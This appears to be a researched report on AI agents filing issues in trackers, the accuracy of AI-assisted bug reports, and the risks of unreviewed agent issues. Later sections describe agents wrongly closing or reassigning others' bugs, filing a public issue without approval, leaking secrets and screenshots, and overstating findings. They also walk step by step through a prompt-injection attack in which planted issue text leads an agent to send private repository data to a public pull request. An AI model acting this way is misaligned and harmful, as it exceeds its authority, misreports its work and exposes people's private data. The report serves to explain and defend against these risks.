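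The figure also combines time spent creating issues with time spent triaging them, and the split between the two is what matters most here. If agents saved an engineer five minutes of writing but added nine minutes of triage, the table would show a rise of four minutes. It would show the same rise if the engineer spent four more minutes writing issues and never looked at the agents'. The average also includes engineers who do no triage, so a few people could be doing much more of it than the average suggests.

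The figures also don't measure how long people spend on each issue. Linear's users created about 3.6 times as many issues in four weeks of June 2026 as in the same weeks of 2025, but Linear doesn't publish the number of users, so the total time they spent is unknown. People may be giving each issue less attention, or there may be more people to read them. The table doesn't include time spent reading issues in Slack, email or a code editor.

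Linear thinks AI has added new work to what people already did. In June 2026, engineers spent an average of two minutes chatting with Linear's AI and one minute handing issues to agents, and their commenting time rose from 35 to 40 minutes. They did not spend noticeably less time on any existing activity. Linear compares this to the Jevons paradox, in which people use more of a resource once they can use it more efficiently. The data fit that idea, but they would also fit if Linear's customers had more work to do that year.

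### Figures from other trackers

Atlassian has published a growth rate for agents' work but not the share of Jira work items that agents create. In its shareholder letter for the quarter that ended in June 2026, Atlassian reported that customers had used MCP to generate nearly four times as many Jira work items and Confluence pages as in the quarter before. (Confluence is its software for shared documents.) The letter doesn't give the starting number or separate the work items from the pages. SaaStr points out that a rise from 2 to 8 per cent in agents' share of Jira work items would fit the reported growth.

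According to the same letter, the number of people using Atlassian's MCP server or its related command-line tool more than doubled in the quarter, to over a million a month, so the average user created less than twice as much as before. Total MCP calls more than quintupled. They grew faster than the number of items and pages they created, so reading, searching and updating now make up a larger share of calls.

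Atlassian has also disclosed that its server handles more than five million tool calls every working day, and that nearly a third of them are writes. That makes roughly eight million writes in a five-day week, over three times the number of issues that agents create in Linear. But most kinds of write don't create an issue. One prompt that Atlassian suggests to developers for the end of the day has the agent log the time spent on each work item, move finished items to a new status and add a one-line comment to each. With ten items, that could take thirty writes and create no issues. Another prompt asks for a single follow-up item after an incident, with the logs attached, an owner assigned and a comment on next steps. The number of issues that agents create in Jira could therefore be above or below Linear's.

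Earlier evidence from Jira suggests a much smaller effect. In another shareholder letter, Atlassian reported that customers who use AI coding tools create about 5 per cent more tasks than those who don't. This comparison counts tasks from every source and includes coding tools whether or not they have access to Jira. The tools also may not have caused the difference, since companies that buy them may have been growing faster anyway.

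Other companies have published even less on this. According to SaaStr, the work management company monday.com has counted more than 1.7 million agent interactions since launch, but there is no total to compare them with and no figure for items created. Its competitor Asana reported how much of its new revenue came from AI products, but not the share of tasks created by agents.

All these companies have a commercial reason to emphasise the growth. Linear sells agents and automations, and Sawers reported in March that the company expected to charge by usage for the more demanding features. Saarinen gave the 50 per cent figure in a post about a share sale that valued Linear at $2.5 billion. Atlassian told its shareholders that customers who adopt MCP buy additional seats faster. The companies can count issues in their own databases more accurately than any outsider, so their counts are probably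 right. Bias is more likely in which numbers they publish and how they label them.

SaaStr argues that a company with an impressive share will publish it, and that Atlassian would have done so if it had one. If that is right, Linear's 50 per cent is near the top of the range and most trackers are well below it. SaaStr is hardly neutral, as it invests in software companies and runs its own operations with more than 20 agents. Saarinen also reports that the number of issues with a pull request attached has grown sevenfold since the start of 2026, which SaaStr treats as proof that the new issues lead to finished work. But Saarinen doesn't say how many of those issues came from agents, and an attached pull request may never be merged.

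The existing independent counts of agent activity on GitHub measure code rather than issues. In *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) searched for traces of coding agents, such as configuration files and credits in code changes. They found such traces in 72 per cent of 12,794 projects created after August 2025, compared with 26 per cent of older projects, and they believe they missed some use. Amplifying, which tracks agents' pull requests, can count exactly only for agents such as Copilot and Devin that act through their own account or workflow. For Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, it relies on users leaving the agent's credit in place. Counting agents' issues on GitHub would involve the same difficulty.

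*Copilot or Culprit?* (2026) examines how AI is changing bug reporting in open-source projects, but even a reliable count of AI-written bug reports would not be directly comparable with Linear's figures. Linear's total also includes other kinds of issue, such as plans and subtasks. An agent can create a dozen of these at a time when a colleague asks it to break up a project, whereas somebody who reports a bug to an open-source project usually reports only one.

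## Are the issues that AI finds or helps to write correct, and do people act on them?

The most detailed evidence on how many issues describe a real problem comes from public bug reports. *Copilot or Culprit?* examines how maintainers responded to 120,918 of them from January 2024 to September 2026. The reports come from 101 open-source projects: the Linux kernel and 100 projects drawn at random from 376 popular GitHub repositories.

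There were too many discussions to read by hand, so a language model labelled each report for AI's role in it, its completeness and the maintainers' verdict. A second model labelled every report again, and three human reviewers settled the disagreements. This procedure catches errors made by one model but misses those made by both.

### How many bug reports involve AI

The researchers found evidence of AI in 3,000 reports, or 2.5 per cent. They classed 2,508 of these as AI-assisted, meaning that a person ran into the bug and then used AI, for example to diagnose it or write the report. They classed another 396 as AI-discovered, meaning that AI found the bug first. Maintainers suspected AI in the other 96, but nobody confirmed it.

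The share of reports that involved AI rose from 0.7 per cent in 2024 to 8.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, and reached 11.1 per cent in September. AI-discovered reports grew fastest, from 23 in all of 2025 to 372 in the first nine months of 2026.

An AI-discovered report doesn't have to come from an agent. A person evidently wrote the one about OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, explaining that a check for missing keys was inverted and that Claude had found the error. Another, about Browser-use, a tool that lets AI agents operate a web browser, consisted of a security scanner's output, with ten findings and the name of the model. The labels don't record who or what submitted a report or whether anyone had asked for it, so they don't show which issues were requested, unrequested or triggered.

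The researchers could also detect AI only where the discussion contained evidence of it, so they may have missed a great deal. curl, a program and library for transferring data, has an estimated thirty billion installations. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *ignore the slop*, an October 2026 post, that AI had played some part in all of the hundreds of vulnerability reports curl had received in the previous few months. The project had once required reporters to declare their use of AI, but people stopped admitting to it after three or four reports, according to LWN, a news site about Linux and free software. AI may be more common in security reports than in ordinary bug reports, but the true share across the 101 projects is probably well above 8 per cent.

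Some of the reports that the study treats as free of AI must have involved hidden AI use, which would make real differences look smaller in its comparisons than they are.

### More complete, but not more often correct

The researchers checked each report for seven elements, including the affected component, the steps to reproduce the fault and the expected behaviour. They rated 50.7 per cent of AI-involved reports as highly complete, compared with 33.8 per cent of the others. Part of that gap comes from differences between projects and periods, but AI-involved reports were still ahead by 8.7 percentage points when compared only with others from the same project and quarter. AI-involved reports were also longer, with a median of 2,573 characters versus 1,636, but about a quarter of them lacked steps to reproduce the bug.

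A complete report can still be wrong. The table shows what maintainers decided.

| AI's part in the report | Valid | Invalid | No clear verdict | Valid, as a share of those decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-discovered | 25.5% | 12.1% | 62.4% | 67.8% |
| AI-assisted | 32.5% | 20.6% | 47.0% | 61.2% |
| Suspected | 22.9% | 36.5% | 40.6% | 38.6% |
| None known | 29.2% | 27.8% | 43.0% | 51.3% |

Among the reports that maintainers decided, they confirmed those involving AI about as often as others from the same project and quarter. The rate was 0.4 percentage points lower for reports involving AI, which is not statistically significant. Across all projects and quarters, maintainers confirmed 61.0 per cent of reports involving AI and 51.3 per cent of the rest, but this gap reflects when and where people filed the reports, not any benefit from AI. Reports involving AI come mostly from recent months,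 and nearly half come from Python projects, which supply only a quarter of all reports.

Most AI-discovered reports get no verdict. Maintainers confirmed a share of them that was 10.9 percentage points lower than for comparable reports, but they didn't reject a significantly larger share. The 67.8 per cent in the last column covers only about 150 of the 396 reports, which may well be the ones that were easiest to check.

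Among AI-involved reports with a verdict, the valid share rose by 4.9 percentage points a quarter, after adjustment for project and AI's role. Better models could explain the rise, but so could maintainers settling the obvious cases and leaving more of the doubtful ones. The share with no clear verdict rose from 43.2 per cent in 2024 to 52.2 per cent in 2026, although the newest reports had also had less time to receive one.

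When maintainers rejected reports, they cited an incorrect technical claim 14.4 percentage points more often for AI-discovered reports than for those with no known AI involvement. The Browser-use report, for instance, described how an attacker might exploit the address from which the program fetches its templates. Someone from the project replied that the address was a constant in the code, pointing to GitHub, so no attacker could set it. In the OpenSSL case, a maintainer confirmed the reported fault, traced it to code copied from another file, and promised a fix and a test. When the rejected reports were AI-assisted rather than AI-discovered, maintainers more often failed to reproduce the problem.

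### Which uses of AI go with valid reports

The researchers also fitted a regression to the 68,773 reports that had a verdict, to see which features were associated with valid reports. They gave the results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If maintainers confirm half of a group of reports, the odds are 0.5 / 0.5, or 1. An odds ratio of 2.25 raises those odds to 2.25, which is a chance of 2.25 / 3.25, or 69 per cent. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference in the odds.

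| What AI helped with | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval | Chance of being valid, if it would otherwise be 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducing and testing | 2.25 | 1.16 to 4.38 | 69% |
| Diagnosing the problem | 1.42 | 1.07 to 1.87 | 59% |
| Recommending a fix | 1.36 | 1.02 to 1.82 | 58% |
| Writing the report | 1.05 | 0.78 to 1.41 | 51% |
| Finding information | 0.93 | 0.72 to 1.20 | 48% |
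| Supporting debugging | 0.66 | 0.39 to 1.12 | 40% |

Only the first two results remain statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. The reproduction result is the largest but also one of the least precise, since AI helped to reproduce the bug in only about 265 reports. It also does not prove that AI's help made those reports better, because a bug that is easy to trigger is easier both for AI to reproduce and for a maintainer to confirm.

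The result for writing comes from a regression that holds a report's completeness constant, and highly complete reports had 1.59 times the odds of moderately complete ones. If AI improves a report by filling in what the reporter would have left out, that benefit is counted under completeness rather than writing. The result suggests that when two reports are equally complete, a maintainer can learn very little about which is right from knowing whether AI helped with the wording.

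How the reporter found the bug mattered at least as much as what AI did. Compared with bugs found in ordinary use, bugs found by reading the source code had 2.82 times the odds of being valid, and bugs found through deliberate testing had 2.25 times the odds.

Maintainers also responded to individual parts of a report. They rejected 8 of the 34 clearly AI-generated reproducers (code or steps that trigger the bug), or 23.5 per cent, compared with 5.1 per cent of other reproducers. This is compatible with the regression, because a reproducer confirms the bug only if it works, and otherwise wastes the maintainer's time. Even in reports they accepted as valid, maintainers rejected about a third of the technical claims and a third of the proposed fixes. A correct issue can therefore still mislead the person or agent trying to fix it.

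### What maintainers do with the reports

The researchers counted what maintainers did within 30 days of each report, such as asking for information, trying to reproduce the bug, reading the code or proposing a fix. Reports with no known AI involvement received an average of 2.00 such actions, and AI-discovered reports received 0.93. Within the same project and quarter, AI-discovered reports received 0.93 fewer actions than those with no known AI involvement. Fewer than one in five AI-discovered reports got any reply from a maintainer.

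Of the 160 AI-discovered reports that closed within 90 days, 96 had no clear verdict, and 71 of those had no comments. *Copilot or Culprit?* attributes this to the origin of the reports. Many start from a suspicion about the code, so no user has run into the bug, and there may be no reporter who can answer questions.

That explanation is plausible, but the data don't establish it. Some projects close inactive issues automatically, which would produce the same pattern. Some of the 71 could also be bugs that maintainers fixed and closed without comment, since the models judged validity from what maintainers wrote.

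AI-assisted reports drew on average 0.46 more actions than comparable reports, and about half of the extra actions were attempts to check the claim. They were also less likely to close within 90 days. Maintainers asked for more information about these reports even though they were more complete. The researchers think maintainers have to ask to separate what the reporter saw from AI-generated assumptions.

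Maintainers have also begun to use AI for this work. The share of their replies that involved AI rose from 0.07 per cent in 2024 to 3.4 per cent in the first nine months of 2026, though five projects accounted for most of the 2026 total. Human maintainers, as opposed to bots, used AI more often on AI-assisted reports than on others, so in some discussions AI is checking claims that AI produced.

### Advice for reporters, and a trial without a control group

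*Copilot or Culprit?* recommends that reporters identify the affected component and version, give the smallest input that triggers the bug and the exact command to run, and show the expected and actual results. They should run any AI-generated tests and label whatever they haven't checked as a hypothesis. If an agent finds a bug, the report should stay a draft until a person has verified its main claim and approved the report. That person should then answer the maintainers' questions.

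Maintainers should ask for the observed failure first, with the AI's diagnosis and proposed fix in a separate section. Before investigating further, they should check whether the software is working as intended. Intended behavior was at least part of the reason for a quarter of the rejections of AI-involved reports. Bots that investigate issues should record which version of the code they inspected, what they ran and what they could not resolve, so the next person can check their work.

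The researchers followed their own advice for reporters when they submitted 53 bug reports. They found the bugs with AI and fuzzing, which feeds a program many generated inputs until one makes it fail. People reran each reproducer on the latest version of the software and looked for signs that the test had misused the software. By the time of writing, maintainers had confirmed 37 reports, rejected two and given no clear verdict on the other 14. The valid share was 69.8 per cent, compared with 25.5 per cent for the AI-discovered reports in the main study.

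The trial had no control group, so it can't show that human checking is as effective as the comparison suggests. Fuzzing produces an input that demonstrably makes the program fail, whereas half of the AI-discovered reports in the main study came from reading code and only 4 per cent from fuzzing. Among fuzzing reports of all kinds that had a verdict, maintainers confirmed 72.7 per cent even without these human checks. The equivalent figure for the trial's 53 reports is higher, at 94.9 per cent, but the people behind them were also specialists who knew what maintainers look for. A controlled trial would have taken one set of AI findings, put a random half through the human checks, and submitted the rest as they were.

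### How curl's problem changed

The quality of AI's reports can change quickly, which project averages don't show. Stenberg's posts about curl track the changes almost week by week, though they concern vulnerability reports, a special kind of issue in which the reporter claims both that a bug exists and that an attacker could exploit it.

During 2025, a growing share of the reports to curl's vulnerability bounty were confident nonsense. By the time the project ended the bounty in January 2026, fewer than 5 per cent were proving to be real vulnerabilities. Yet AI also produced useful findings for curl in the same period. Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] October 17, 2025*, told the project's mailing list that the team had worked through 809 potential issues from two AI code analysers, ZeroPath and Aisle, and had confirmed and fixed about 15 per cent. That figure includes bugs that were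 not vulnerabilities, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. The lists also came from two researchers who knew the tools, while anyone hoping for a payment could submit to the bounty.

In March 2026 the project resumed taking reports through HackerOne, a company that runs such programmes. By April about 16 per cent of the reports described real vulnerabilities, as high a share as before AI, and many more of the rest described a genuine bug. In October Stenberg wrote that the junk had practically disappeared since the spring and that the challenge had become "high volume, high quality".

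Curl's bounty had ended only weeks before this change, so curl's figures alone can't show whether better models or the lack of a reward improved the reports. But Linux maintainers noticed a similar shift at about the same time, which the end of curl's bounty can't explain, so better tools probably account for much of the improvement.

AI still overstates what it finds. In May 2026 curl received an analysis of its code by Anthropic's Mythos model that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The curl team accepted one as a vulnerability, classed another as an ordinary bug, and found that the other three described documented behaviour. The analysis also listed about twenty ordinary bugs, with barely any false positives. In June a security engineer spent a week on curl's code, presumably with OpenAI's models. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, counted 22 issues from that week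 and, at that point, one confirmed vulnerability.

The largest test came on 5 November, when curl received an automated email from an Anthropic scanning service it had joined, reporting 45 vulnerabilities. Stenberg wrote in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that he filed them as GitHub issues with a script and a good deal of manual work, spreading them over several days to avoid overwhelming his colleagues. The team confirmed five as vulnerabilities, judged 36 to be ordinary bugs and decided three were not bugs. The last finding had the facts backwards, and its suggested patch would have created the weakness it was meant to fix.

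The service was right 11 per cent or 91 per cent of the time, depending on the definition. Such findings are fairly reliable for telling whether the code has a fault, but anyone who uses them to decide what is urgent will be wrong most of the time. curl had also raised its threshold for a low-severity vulnerability, which reduced the lower figure further. In other trackers, an agent's estimate of an issue's priority may likewise be much less reliable than its description of the problem.

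People acted on these issues, though eleven of the reported bugs were still pending when Stenberg wrote his post. He observed that AI tends to find problems no user has run into, which makes many of them less important. He said curl might leave the service if the findings stayed so trivial.

### Linux and Firefox

Willy Tarreau, a Linux kernel maintainer who also leads the HAProxy project, said that the kernel's security list had received two or three reports a week about two years earlier (quoted in Willison, 2026). Over the following year that rose to about ten a week, which he attributed to AI slop, meaning careless AI output. He said that since the start of 2026 the list had received five to ten reports a day, and that most were correct. Greg Kroah-Hartman, another senior kernel maintainer, said in The Register's *Linux kernel czar says AI bug reports aren't slop anymore* (2026) that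 something had happened a month before and "now we have real reports".

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, announced in March 2026 that it had validated and fixed vulnerabilities found by AI, using test cases that reproduced them. The work was a collaboration with Anthropic, so money and expert staff could have explained the result. In a public thread, hanno (2026) recalled thinking that anyone with such resources could have found many bugs in Firefox, but concluded that such finds were now turning up everywhere. Kroah-Hartman replied that the change was real. When Stenberg asked other projects in April, people from more than two dozen, including Firefox and Linux, told him that they saw the same trend. He called the poll unscientific, and maintainers with something to report were more likely to answer.

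Correct reports brought a new problem, duplicates, because many people run similar tools on the same code. Tarreau said that duplicates now arrived daily, though the list had never received any before. The list was private, so reporters couldn't see what others had sent. In May Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the list "almost entirely unmanageable", according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports*. Idempotency keys can't catch these duplicates.

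The kernel project responded by changing what it asks for. In *Documentation*, Tarreau (2026) proposed an addition to the kernel's guide for reporting security bugs. It asks for short plain-text reports that put the essential facts first and leave out speculation about possible consequences. Reporters should also include a reproducer and a fix, and test both. Tarreau warns that if the tool can't produce a working reproducer, people should seriously doubt the report. This advice, which came from experience, is close to what *Copilot or Culprit?* recommends based on statistics.

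In November, *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that Linux 7.4 includes a further revision of the guide, with rules for bugs that AI found. These bugs now go through the public process with no period of secrecy. According to *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* (Rudra, 2026), this is because AI finds the same bugs so quickly that secrecy only delays the fix. curl made a similar change on 26 October, when it began asking people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities as ordinary GitHub issues.

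Kernel maintainers have acted on many of the reports. TechSpot (2026) described a chart by Kroah-Hartman in which officially catalogued vulnerabilities per kernel release rose from about 500 to more than 1,500. AI tools found most of the recent ones. The vast majority were low-priority or affected obsolete code, so the rise doesn't mean that Linux became three times safer or more dangerous. Maintainers sometimes responded by deleting the code. Earlier in the year they removed a batch of old drivers and the whole subsystem for ISDN, an old telephone standard, which together had dozens of vulnerabilities.

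### What correct reports cost

Maintainers spend longer on correct reports than they did when most reports were junk and could be discarded once the error was found. In May, Stenberg listed the steps: verify the claim, assess its importance, write a patch, work out when the bug first appeared, write a public advisory, and discuss it all with the reporter. curl was then receiving more than one security report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. Stenberg was used to 50-hour weeks but was now working more than ever, and he wrote that his wife had voiced concern about his hours for the first time.

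*Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) announced a release for 14 October that would fix 22 vulnerabilities. One was rated high severity, a rating curl had given only twice since 2021. Stenberg says AI played a part in every recent report, so it probably helped find that one too. A project that ignored the many AI-assisted reports would therefore sooner or later miss a serious vulnerability.

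curl did ignore it for one month. The maintainers took no vulnerability reports in July 2026, and within days they felt free to review other people's contributions and improve the documentation again. Stenberg called it possibly the project's best decision in a long while. Nobody needed an emergency fix during the break, though he conceded that it was too early to know whether attackers had gained from it.

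Two other organisations, HackerOne and Google, suspended some of their vulnerability-reporting channels for longer. Google's pause, in its programme for open-source software, began on 1 October 2026. *Copilot or Culprit?* cites press coverage that gives the two suspensions different causes. In its April headline about HackerOne, Dark Reading referred to a "remediation crisis", meaning more real flaws than people could fix, while BleepingComputer's October headline about Google cited a surge of AI spam. Other projects may therefore still receive junk reports even if curl no longer does.

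A case from Linux supports that. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* quotes a reviewer who quit reviewing because he was wasting time on AI slop. He reviewed patches rather than bug reports, and a bad patch can take longer to assess than a bad report.

Linus Torvalds said that floods of AI reports can burn out small teams and lone maintainers, especially when the reporter never answers a follow-up question, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds on How AI is Impacting the Hunt for Linux Kernel*. *Copilot or Culprit?* also suggests this lack of contact with the reporter as a reason why AI-discovered reports go unanswered.

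The number of AI-prompted reports and patches may also fall as fewer easy bugs remain for AI to find. In November, Torvalds suggested that the worst of the AI-prompted patches might be over, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026). Only weeks earlier, when curl changed its reporting rules, Stenberg had written that he saw no end to the reports and expected no decrease for several months.

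### How far this applies to company trackers

All of this evidence comes from public projects, where strangers send reports to maintainers who have no duty to act on them. Inside a company, somebody who doubts an agent's issue can often ask the colleague whose task the agent was doing. Staff also have a duty to deal with their team's issues, so they may ignore fewer of them. The figures from Linear and Atlassian don't show how many of the issues were correct.

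Company trackers also contain a different mix of issues. *Copilot or Culprit?* leaves out feature requests, and the curl and Linux accounts concern security, whereas agents in a company tracker also file plans, subtasks and follow-up work. Unlike a bug report, which is correct if the bug exists, a subtask is good only if it is worth doing, and the maintainers' verdicts in these studies don't measure that.

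The value of giving readers something they can check probably does carry over. The agent that repaired the online shop's checkout could point to a failed search test, which the search team could run within minutes. If the agent had reported only that the search code looked inefficient, the team would have had a theory to investigate and no user complaint to support it. In open source, such reports mostly stay open or are closed without anyone deciding whether they are correct, and a wrong one does little further harm. In a tracker where another agent picks up new issues and starts writing code, a wrong report could lead to a change in the product before anyone has checked it.

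## What can go wrong when an agent's issue takes effect without review?

SEARCH-412, the issue about the shop's product search, takes effect only when a person or program reads it, such as a team lead who sorts issues by priority, a stranger browsing a public tracker, or a coding agent that picks up new issues. If nobody reviews it first, the issue can delay better work, reveal private information or lead agents to do more work. An outsider can also plant text in the tracker that changes what an agent does.

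There are documented cases of leaks and of attacks through planted text. The evidence for displaced work comes mostly from open source. Nobody has published a case of agents' issues multiplying out of control, although smaller loops have happened.

### A bad issue pushes aside better work

The agent gave SEARCH-412 a priority of 2, so a search team that works from the top of its list will take it before a customer's report with a priority of 3. That order may well be wrong, because AI judges urgency less well than it describes faults, as the curl project found. If the failed test is out of date, the team has lost an afternoon and the customer has waited longer. Anyone can close SEARCH-412 in seconds, but that doesn't recover the lost time, and nothing in the tracker shows that the customer's report would otherwise have come first.

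Trivial issues used to do little harm because they sat untouched at the bottom of a backlog. A coding agent will work on them, and a person then has to review the code. LinearB, which sells software for measuring development teams, analysed 8.1 million pull requests for its 2026 benchmarks. According to LinearB's *AI in software development*, a quarter of the pull requests that agents opened waited at least 17.6 hours for a reviewer, compared with 3.4 hours for code written without AI. Teams merged 32.7 per cent of AI pull requests within 30 days, against 84.4 per cent of unassisted ones. LinearB suggests three reasons: companies often point agents at low-priority backlog items, ownership is unclear, and reviewers are reluctant to take on large AI changes. The data don't show how much each contributes.

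In open source, the lost time is well documented. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation estimated that a popular project used to get two or three bug reports a week, and said that some now get hundreds at once, according to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026). During their month without vulnerability reports, curl's maintainers got back to other work, which gives some idea of what the reports had displaced. Many of those reports were correct, though, so the time wasn't all wasted. No company has published a similar account of its own tracker. Agents' issues plausibly displace work there too, probably often in small amounts, but nobody has measured it.

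An agent can also displace work by changing existing issues, and permission to create issues often comes with permission to edit them. In May 2026 Adam Williamson, who works on the Linux distribution Fedora, found that an agent had been altering other people's bug reports. It had assigned many of them to the account it was using, though It's FOSS explains that Fedora expects the assignee to be someone who can fix the bug. It closed others before the fix had reached Fedora's users, and dismissed some as not being bugs, with plausible but wrong comments. A wrongly closed bug drops off the list of open work, so its maintainer has no reason to look at it again.

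Each of these edits was easy to reverse, but somebody had to find it first. Williamson (2026) went through the account's history and asked other Fedora developers to help look for more edits. The account's owner denied being behind the agent and told Williamson that the credentials had been compromised.

### An issue reveals private information

An agent often has access to information that readers of its issue should not see. It may have read the company's code, a customer's complaint and the developer's settings during the same task. A good bug report includes logs and environment details, so an agent trying to write one has a reason to copy them into the issue.

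A developer who writes as nibzard left OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, working overnight on firmware that stalled in an emulator called Wokwi. Codex couldn't find the cause, so it filed an issue in Wokwi's public GitHub tracker from the developer's account. In *AI Agent Filed an Issue As Me*, nibzard says he had wanted the agent to be able to escalate problems but never approved this report. The report was good, with steps to reproduce the fault and a working program for comparison. It also included serial logs, file paths and details of his set-up. None of these were secret, and Wokwi's maintainer was friendly about it, so the only harm was that it took some of the maintainer's time. If Codex had been working on a company's unreleased product, the same behaviour could have caused a serious leak.

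A worse case came from OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on users' own machines. In March 2026 the security firm GoPlus reported that OpenClaw had published more than 100 lines of environment variables in a GitHub issue, including authentication tokens and keys for the messaging service Telegram. According to an explanation relayed by Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, the agent had built a shell command to create the issue, and the issue's text contained the word "set" between backticks. The shell runs anything between backticks as a command and inserts the output, and `set` on its own prints every variable. Nobody had attacked the agent, and the intended text was harmless. The account is second-hand, but shells do work this way. A tool call that passes the description to the tracker as plain data avoids the problem.

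The largest known leak of this type involved pull requests rather than issues. Glow's *PixelLeak*, published in September 2026, identified more than 13,000 internal images that developers at over 300 organisations had exposed on GitHub. Heaton (2026), in *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself*, describes how it happened. Developers asked agents to show reviewers what a change looked like, but GitHub's command-line program couldn't attach pictures to a pull request. The agents instead put the screenshots in a new public repository and linked to them from the private pull request. Some images showed customers' billing records or an internal payments console. In 93 per cent of cases, the repository belonged to an employee's personal account, where the company's security checks wouldn't find it. An agent adding screenshots to a bug report could expose them in the same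 way.

Closing an issue doesn't undo a leak, because the text stays readable. Deleting the issue helps, but public archives and the project's subscribers may already have copies. The developer can make a leaked key useless by replacing it within minutes of noticing, but has no similar fix for a customer's leaked billing history.

A leak can also happen within a company. An agent might read a confidential discussion about redundancies, then mention it in an issue that every employee can open. This is plausible because the agent may use the access of a manager who can see both the discussion and the issue tracker, but there seems to be no published case.

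### An issue starts more work

Some trackers now let an issue start work without anybody picking it up. The Jira feature that turns backlogs into pull requests does this. Atlassian also markets its agents for vetting backlog ideas, according to Woollacott, so an agent could both judge an issue and carry it out. Smaller projects have built their own versions. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) describes a GitHub project called Chained, where a script looks for a hidden marker in each issue and uses it to route the issue to a particular Copilot agent.

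If the coding agent files follow-up issues while it works, and other agents pick those up, the result is a chain. Its length depends on the average number of new issues that each issue leads to, which we can call *r*. One issue leads to *r* issues in the next round, *r*² in the round after that, and so on. Let *T* be the average total, including the first issue:

*T* = 1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + …

If each issue leads to an average of *r* new issues, one initial issue produces an average total of *T* = 1 + *r* + *r*² + … issues, including itself. The terms after the 1 add up to *rT*, so *T* = 1 + *rT*, which gives *T* = 1/(1 − *r*) when *r* is below 1. When *r* is exactly 1, every round adds one issue on average, so the total has no limit. When *r* is above 1, each round is larger on average than the one before.

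| New issues per issue (*r*) | Average total from one issue |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 1 | No limit; 51 after 50 rounds |
| 1.1 | No limit; about 1,280 after 50 rounds |

The total is very sensitive to *r* when *r* is close to 1. A change in the agent's instructions that raises *r* from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the number of issues, and another small change could make the total grow without limit. A team that watches only the number of issues might notice the problem late, because a chain with an *r* of 1.1 looks much like one with 0.9 for the first few rounds.

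A short trial can also mislead because most chains can die out even when *r* is above 1. Suppose that 40 per cent of issues lead to three new ones each and the other 60 per cent lead to none. Then *r* is 1.2, and the average total grows without limit. But if the issues behave independently, about 82 per cent of chains still die out, most of them after only a few issues. A team that tried this on three issues would have a better than even chance of seeing every chain stop and concluding that the set-up was safe.

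A person who decides which issues go to agents can lower *r* a lot. If an agent files three new issues for each one it works on, and a person passes on a quarter of them, *r* is 3 × 0.25, or 0.75. One initial issue then leads, on average, to four issues that agents work on (including the first) and nine that the person reads and turns down. If the person passes on half of the new issues, *r* is 1.5 and the chain can grow without limit. Review prevents this only if the reviewer is strict enough, and a tired reviewer who approves a larger share of issues as the list gets longer will raise *r*.

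Real chains eventually stop growing because projects run out of faults, triage merges duplicates, and the account that pays for the model reaches its spending limit. These limits also make *r* change over time, although the formula treats it as constant. A chain can still fill a backlog and use up a budget before any of them takes effect.

Neither OpenAI nor the tracker companies have published a value of *r*. OpenAI's Symphony has the features needed for a chain, but a developer is supposed to review new issues before agents get them. A runaway chain of issues is therefore plausible, but none has been documented.

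Agents and bots have also got stuck in smaller loops. In *How I Debugged My Own Spam*, Bob (2026) describes an agent that posted more than 45 requests to an AI code reviewer in six hours, across four pull requests. The post traces this to six faults, including checks that allowed a request whenever they failed and decisions based on outdated information. One attempted fix triggered new requests. In *It looks like the status/need-triage label was removed*, nickswalker points to a public issue in Google's Gemini CLI project where bots kept replying to each other about a label. Both loops produced comments rather than new issues, so they were a nuisance but did little lasting harm.

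The harm from a longer chain would depend on how far the work got. People can close a thousand issues in bulk and reject the pull requests. They can usually revert merged code too, but that doesn't recall emails the code sent to customers or restore data it deleted. If LinearB's figures are typical, people now stop most of this work at the pull request. That protects the product, but reviewers still spend time on the work, and the chain can continue because an agent can file follow-up issues whether or not anyone merges its code.

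### An outsider steers the agent through the tracker

An AI model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. Someone who knows that an agent will read an issue can add instructions to it that the agent may follow. This is called prompt injection, and trackers are vulnerable to it because many accept text from strangers.

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrated the problem in May 2025 with GitHub's MCP server. The security company set up an account with one public repository and several private ones, and the data moved in four steps:

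1. An attacker filed an issue containing planted text in the public repository.
2. The account's owner asked an agent to look at the repository's open issues, and the agent read the planted text.
3. The agent used the owner's access to read the private repositories.
4. It put what it found into a pull request in the public repository, where the attacker could read it.

The demonstration exposed the names of private projects, a plan to move abroad and a salary. The attacker never had access to the private repositories, and every tool worked as designed. Invariant Labs therefore concluded that GitHub couldn't fix the problem by patching its server. The agent ran in Claude Desktop, which by default asks the user to confirm each tool call, but Invariant Labs pointed out that many users choose "Always Allow". heise's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* said the attack presumes some recklessness by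 the user, which it considered realistic.

In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison explained the case with three conditions he calls the "lethal trifecta": the agent has access to private data, reads text that an attacker could have written, and can send information out. Data theft of this kind needs all three. He had been worried about people combining several MCP servers that each met one condition, and found that GitHub's server met all three on its own.

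A public tracker meets two of the conditions by itself, because an agent that reads it is exposed to text written by strangers, and any issue the agent creates there is visible to them. Access to a single source of private data then meets the remaining condition. Keeping the tracker private doesn't always keep out strangers' text, because many private trackers copy in customers' complaints or issues from a public project.

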